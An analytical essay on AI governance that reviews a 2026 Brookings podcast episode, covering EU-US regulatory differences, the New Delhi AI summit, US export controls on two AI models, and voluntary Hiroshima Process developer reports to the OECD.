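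The EU and the United States took up some of this. In December 2022, their joint Trade and Technology Council published a roadmap calling for a shared understanding of terms such as risk and risk tolerance (TTC, 2022). Agreement on banned uses has been slower. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* still lists limits on high-risk AI as an area for the two sides to work on.

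By 2025, Kerry was describing the finished Act in fairly neutral terms, as an attempt to create a single European market and to set rules for the world. He and his co-authors called the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) more flexible than the Act, but they did not suggest that either side should adopt the other's approach. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, a follow-up to their report, argues that well-connected rules can form a coherent system even if they never converge.

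Others think the Act is too weak. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, argues that the Act leaves crucial regulatory tasks largely to AI providers, without adequate oversight or effective redress. The 2021 report was more open to companies assessing themselves, on the grounds that developers know best how their systems work. That knowledge is useful, but companies still have an incentive to pass their own products.

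### Selling one medical system in both markets

Suppose a company makes software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest scans. In the EU, the software would normally be a high-risk system because it is a medical device that needs certification from an independent body. The company would have to meet the duties in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which according to the University of Washington include risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would review the software as a medical device. The company could use NIST's framework to help manage risks, but it wouldn't have to.

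Much of the work could serve both markets. The company could test the software once on a varied set of patients, keep one record of its training data and write one plan for dealing with errors. If European and American regulators relied on the same international standards, more of the paperwork would match.

The approvals would still be separate. The United States has three classes of medical device and the EU has four, so the same risk level can lead to different procedures. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers, but following NIST's framework gives it no such presumption.

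The US and EU may also weigh risks differently. Meltzer and Tielemans noted that US policy required regulators to consider how much AI reduces existing risks, while the draft Act did not explicitly address this. So if the software misses some tumours but fewer than radiologists do, an American reviewer might give more weight to the comparison with radiologists, and a European one to the tumours missed. The difference is probably small in medicine, because European medical device law already weighs benefits against risks.

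The company could sell in both places with one approval only if the EU and the United States recognised each other's assessments. Meltzer and Tielemans expected this to be difficult if some EU countries enforced the Act better than others, since American regulators would have to trust certificates from all of them.

Medical software is one of the easier cases, because the EU and the US both have experienced regulators for it. A program that ranks job applicants would also be high-risk in the EU, but its maker could generally assess it without an outside body. No US federal agency approves such programs before they go on sale, so the EU would have no American approval to recognise.

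## Risk, developer reporting and government skills in the February 2026 episode

Kerry also gave Tanner short answers on severe risk, company reporting, government skills and India. Events later in 2026 bear on most of them.

### The summits' move away from safety

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series whose agenda had widened since 2023.

| Summit | Date | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK | November 2023 | Serious risks from advanced AI |
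| Seoul | May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris | February 2025 | "Action", an agenda much broader than safety |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | "Impact", meaning practical uses and who benefits |

Tanner asked whether the new emphasis would change the questions policymakers ask, and Kerry thought it would. In the Brookings transcript, he said the shift from safety to deployment started in Paris. He called existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, important but "somewhat abstract and longer term". He said many countries care more about nearer problems and about "how do we get our hands on it?" He was partly describing what he had heard in the Forum for Cooperation on AI, though he gave no sign of disagreeing.

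His 2025 report on network governance makes the same point more sharply, saying that "most with little AI see not deploying it as the existential risk". But Kerry and colleagues took severe risk more seriously there than he did on the podcast. They treated AI's potential use in developing biological weapons as a known problem, and they quoted an expert panel's finding that developers "still understand little" about how their models operate. The two are consistent if by existential risk Kerry meant something like people losing control of AI rather than criminals misusing it, but he didn't say which he meant.

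The case against the shift is mostly about timing. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a risk is clear. According to a briefing that Kerry co-wrote for Brookings, the panel also found that the software work AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, the work they can handle grows three- to eightfold in a year. The last two summits were about a year apart, so a risk that looks distant at one summit could be pressing by the next. The panel made no policy recommendations and did not ask the summits to return to safety.

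The UN's July meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, and only governments put capacity-building first. So Kerry was right about what governments want, but summits that follow their priorities will probably give safety less attention than most other groups want.

In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Nidhi Singh defends the new agenda by arguing that development and the spread of AI are legitimate goals for global cooperation and need not wait until safety is dealt with. That seems right, but a country that imports AI is also exposed to its faults. India can decide how its hospitals use an American model, but it can do little about a dangerous capability in the model itself. A summit that the model's developers attend is one of the few places where India could raise the problem.

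By the summer, the US government was treating severe risk mainly as a national security issue. An executive order on 2 June set up a classified process for identifying the most powerful models and a voluntary scheme for government access before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official saying the department acted after another company claimed it could get round Mythos's safeguards. Yet at the UN in July, the American representative talked about adoption and economic growth. The European Union's representative called for independent scientific evidence and warned of a race to the bottom.

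Kerry described the diplomatic mood accurately. His phrase "longer term" looks less accurate, at least for misuse, because the US government restricted two models over a security risk four months after the episode.

### How the Hiroshima reports came about

Tabassi said in the episode that the field lacks agreed standards for testing AI, for reporting on it and for deploying it. She also described three ways governments try to assign responsibility:

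- They can hold the organisation that uses a system responsible, because it knows the setting best.
- They can require developers of the most advanced models to test them and disclose information before release.
- They can agree on common standards, so that one country accepts tests done in another.

Kerry said the Hiroshima process gives governments and companies something to build on, and that many such channels are needed.

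The G7 launched the process at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, after ChatGPT and similar systems had spread quickly. By December its ministers had adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers with 11 recommended actions, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly. The code included no way to show whether developers followed it. G7 ministers promised one in March 2024. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025.

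The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections. Some questions cover how a company classifies risks, whether it brings in outside experts and how it tests a model before moving it beyond development. Others cover the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), sources of training data and labels on AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

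### What the first reports contained

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, examined the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed others. Brookings published the study with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, a month before the podcast. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

The reports were hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one was mostly about specific models. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other pages, which companies can change or delete.

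Most answers were also general. Companies often didn't distinguish what they already did from what they planned. They described red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Some of the largest developers, which had the most to report and faced the most public scrutiny, gave less detail than smaller firms trying to prove themselves. The answers lacked detail partly because many questions were only about whether a company did something.

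The OECD was more optimistic about the early reports, concluding that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks (OECD, 2025). That may be true, but the reports mainly show that companies describe sophisticated methods, and give much less evidence of how well those methods work.

Bogen and colleagues recommended mixing open questions with structured ones, giving examples of good answers and making reports easier to compare. They also wanted companies to say which parts an outsider had audited, and governments to consider giving credit for good reports when they buy AI. They suggested a lighter version for smaller firms.

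The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May with a simpler form and separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI (OECD, 2026). These changes did not come solely from the Brookings report, since Audrey Plonk of the OECD had told Kerry in January that it was already working on a lighter version, according to the transcript of Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

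Participation has grown since the first round, which produced 25 reports. The OECD's list shows another 35 published between 2 October and 19 November 2026. Ten of the new reports are from France, which held the G7 presidency and had none in the first round. The G7's digital ministers welcomed the new version in May, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. However, the G7 leaders' texts in June didn't mention the process.

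### What voluntary reports can show

A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers could use the reports to see whether each says it hires outside testers or avoids the question. It could then ask both suppliers better questions and later hold them to their public statements. Bogen and colleagues also found that writing the report can help companies internally by exposing gaps and clarifying who is responsible for what.

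The hospital could not tell whether the answers were true, because the OECD does not review or verify submissions. The OECD also states that taking part does not certify that a company follows the code. The hospital would not learn how often the testers broke the system unless the supplier volunteered the figure.

Companies can also choose not to report at all. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral had pledged in May to file a Hiroshima report, but neither it nor DeepSeek was on the OECD's list at the end of November. An outside grader is a useful check on self-reporting because it can assess companies whether or not they volunteer.

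Kerry's enthusiasm for the framework seems reasonable if he sees it as a first step, which is roughly how he described it on the podcast. Without audits, the reports are weak evidence of safety. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have filed reports, are Brookings donors. Joshua Meltzer, one of Kerry's co-authors, had left for Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out, as the study discloses.

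### Talent, money and the spread of AI

Tanner asked how much technical skill inside government matters, and Kerry called it "hugely important". He said governments have significant gaps in expertise, and that officials find it harder than private employees to experiment with AI, partly for security reasons. He also said that AI is concentrated in a few countries because of talent as well as wealth, and that people adopt it most where there is the most talent and training.

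The evidence that wealth explains who builds AI is stronger. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Kerry's 2025 report described Europe as a centre of AI research that wasn't producing enough start-ups to draw investment. It cited estimates of $763 billion in total US investment in AI, against $46 billion for France and Germany combined. These figures don't contradict Kerry, who said only that wealth was not the whole explanation.

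Kerry's claim about adoption is harder to check. The UN panel lists talent among the causes of the AI divide, alongside infrastructure and the capacity of public services. This fits his view, but the panel doesn't say how much each cause matters. Rich countries tend to have more training, better networks and more money to spend on software, so even a close correlation between skills and adoption wouldn't show that one causes the other. Some 2.2 billion people are still offline, and training alone won't give them access to AI. Kerry allowed for this by naming communications infrastructure as well as talent.

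Governments themselves ranked capacity-building first in the UN consultation, which offers some support for his view of them. But capacity can mean chips and funding as well as trained officials, so the ranking doesn't measure how much governments lack skills.

### India's mix of American and Chinese models

Kerry called India "pragmatic". When Tanner asked about the summit's slogan, "people, planet and progress", Kerry instead discussed the summit's exhibition of working AI products and the digital payment and identity systems India uses to deliver public services. He later said that India builds heavily on American models and also uses China's DeepSeek.

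Shatakratu Sahu of the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum said on a panel Kerry moderated in January that India was mostly using American models, along with whatever open-source models were available, and concentrating on applications. That supports the part of Kerry's claim about American models. DeepSeek's models are openly available, so Kerry's claim is plausible, but Sahu didn't mention them and Kerry gave no figures.

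India's rules are similarly pragmatic. Its November 2025 guidelines are voluntary, and Sahu expected no new AI law soon. The government plans to rely on existing laws and amend them where they don't cover a specific harm. It is also giving 12 start-ups subsidised computing power to build Indian models, so it has a partial fallback if foreign suppliers withdraw.

That fallback looked more valuable in June, when the US export controls on Anthropic's two models applied to every country outside the United States. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) warned that other countries' frustration with the United States and their ambitions for AI sovereignty could hinder American AI exports. Access returned on 1 July, but countries that build on American models now know Washington can cut them off at short notice. India's use of several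 suppliers is a sensible response, though using DeepSeek exposes it to the Chinese government.

### What the summit produced

At the end of the episode, Kerry said that the summit's impact would depend on what it did "on the ground": follow-up on standards and measures, adoption of specific technologies, and growth in knowledge and talent.

Delegates from over 100 countries and more than 20 heads of state attended the summit, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) counted 89 signatories to the New Delhi Declaration, including the United States and China. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) took the American signature as a sign that Washington may support voluntary, nonbinding cooperation. That is useful diplomatically, but a nonbinding declaration falls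 short of the follow-up on standards that Kerry had in mind.

There were more results on technology. India announced eight domestic models intended to cover all 22 of its recognised languages, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. The models would meet his test of adoption if hospitals and schools used them. The summit deserves only part of the credit, because India's ambassador had said in January that models from an existing government programme would be launched there.

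The Future of Privacy Forum's *Taking stock* points to growing interest in sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. This is closer to the practical follow-up Kerry wanted, but it does not yet provide an agreed way to measure whether a system is safe.

Hiroshima reporting, which Kerry had promoted on the podcast, made little visible progress in India. The OECD and the Indian technology company Infosys helped host an event about it at the summit. Sahu had warned in January that this kind of visibility would not be enough, because he had never seen Indian policymakers treat the framework as their preferred voluntary scheme. He suggested working with India's sector regulators and giving companies that report an advantage in government contracting. At the end of November, Infosys was still the only Indian company on the OECD's list, and it had published its first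 report seven weeks before the summit.
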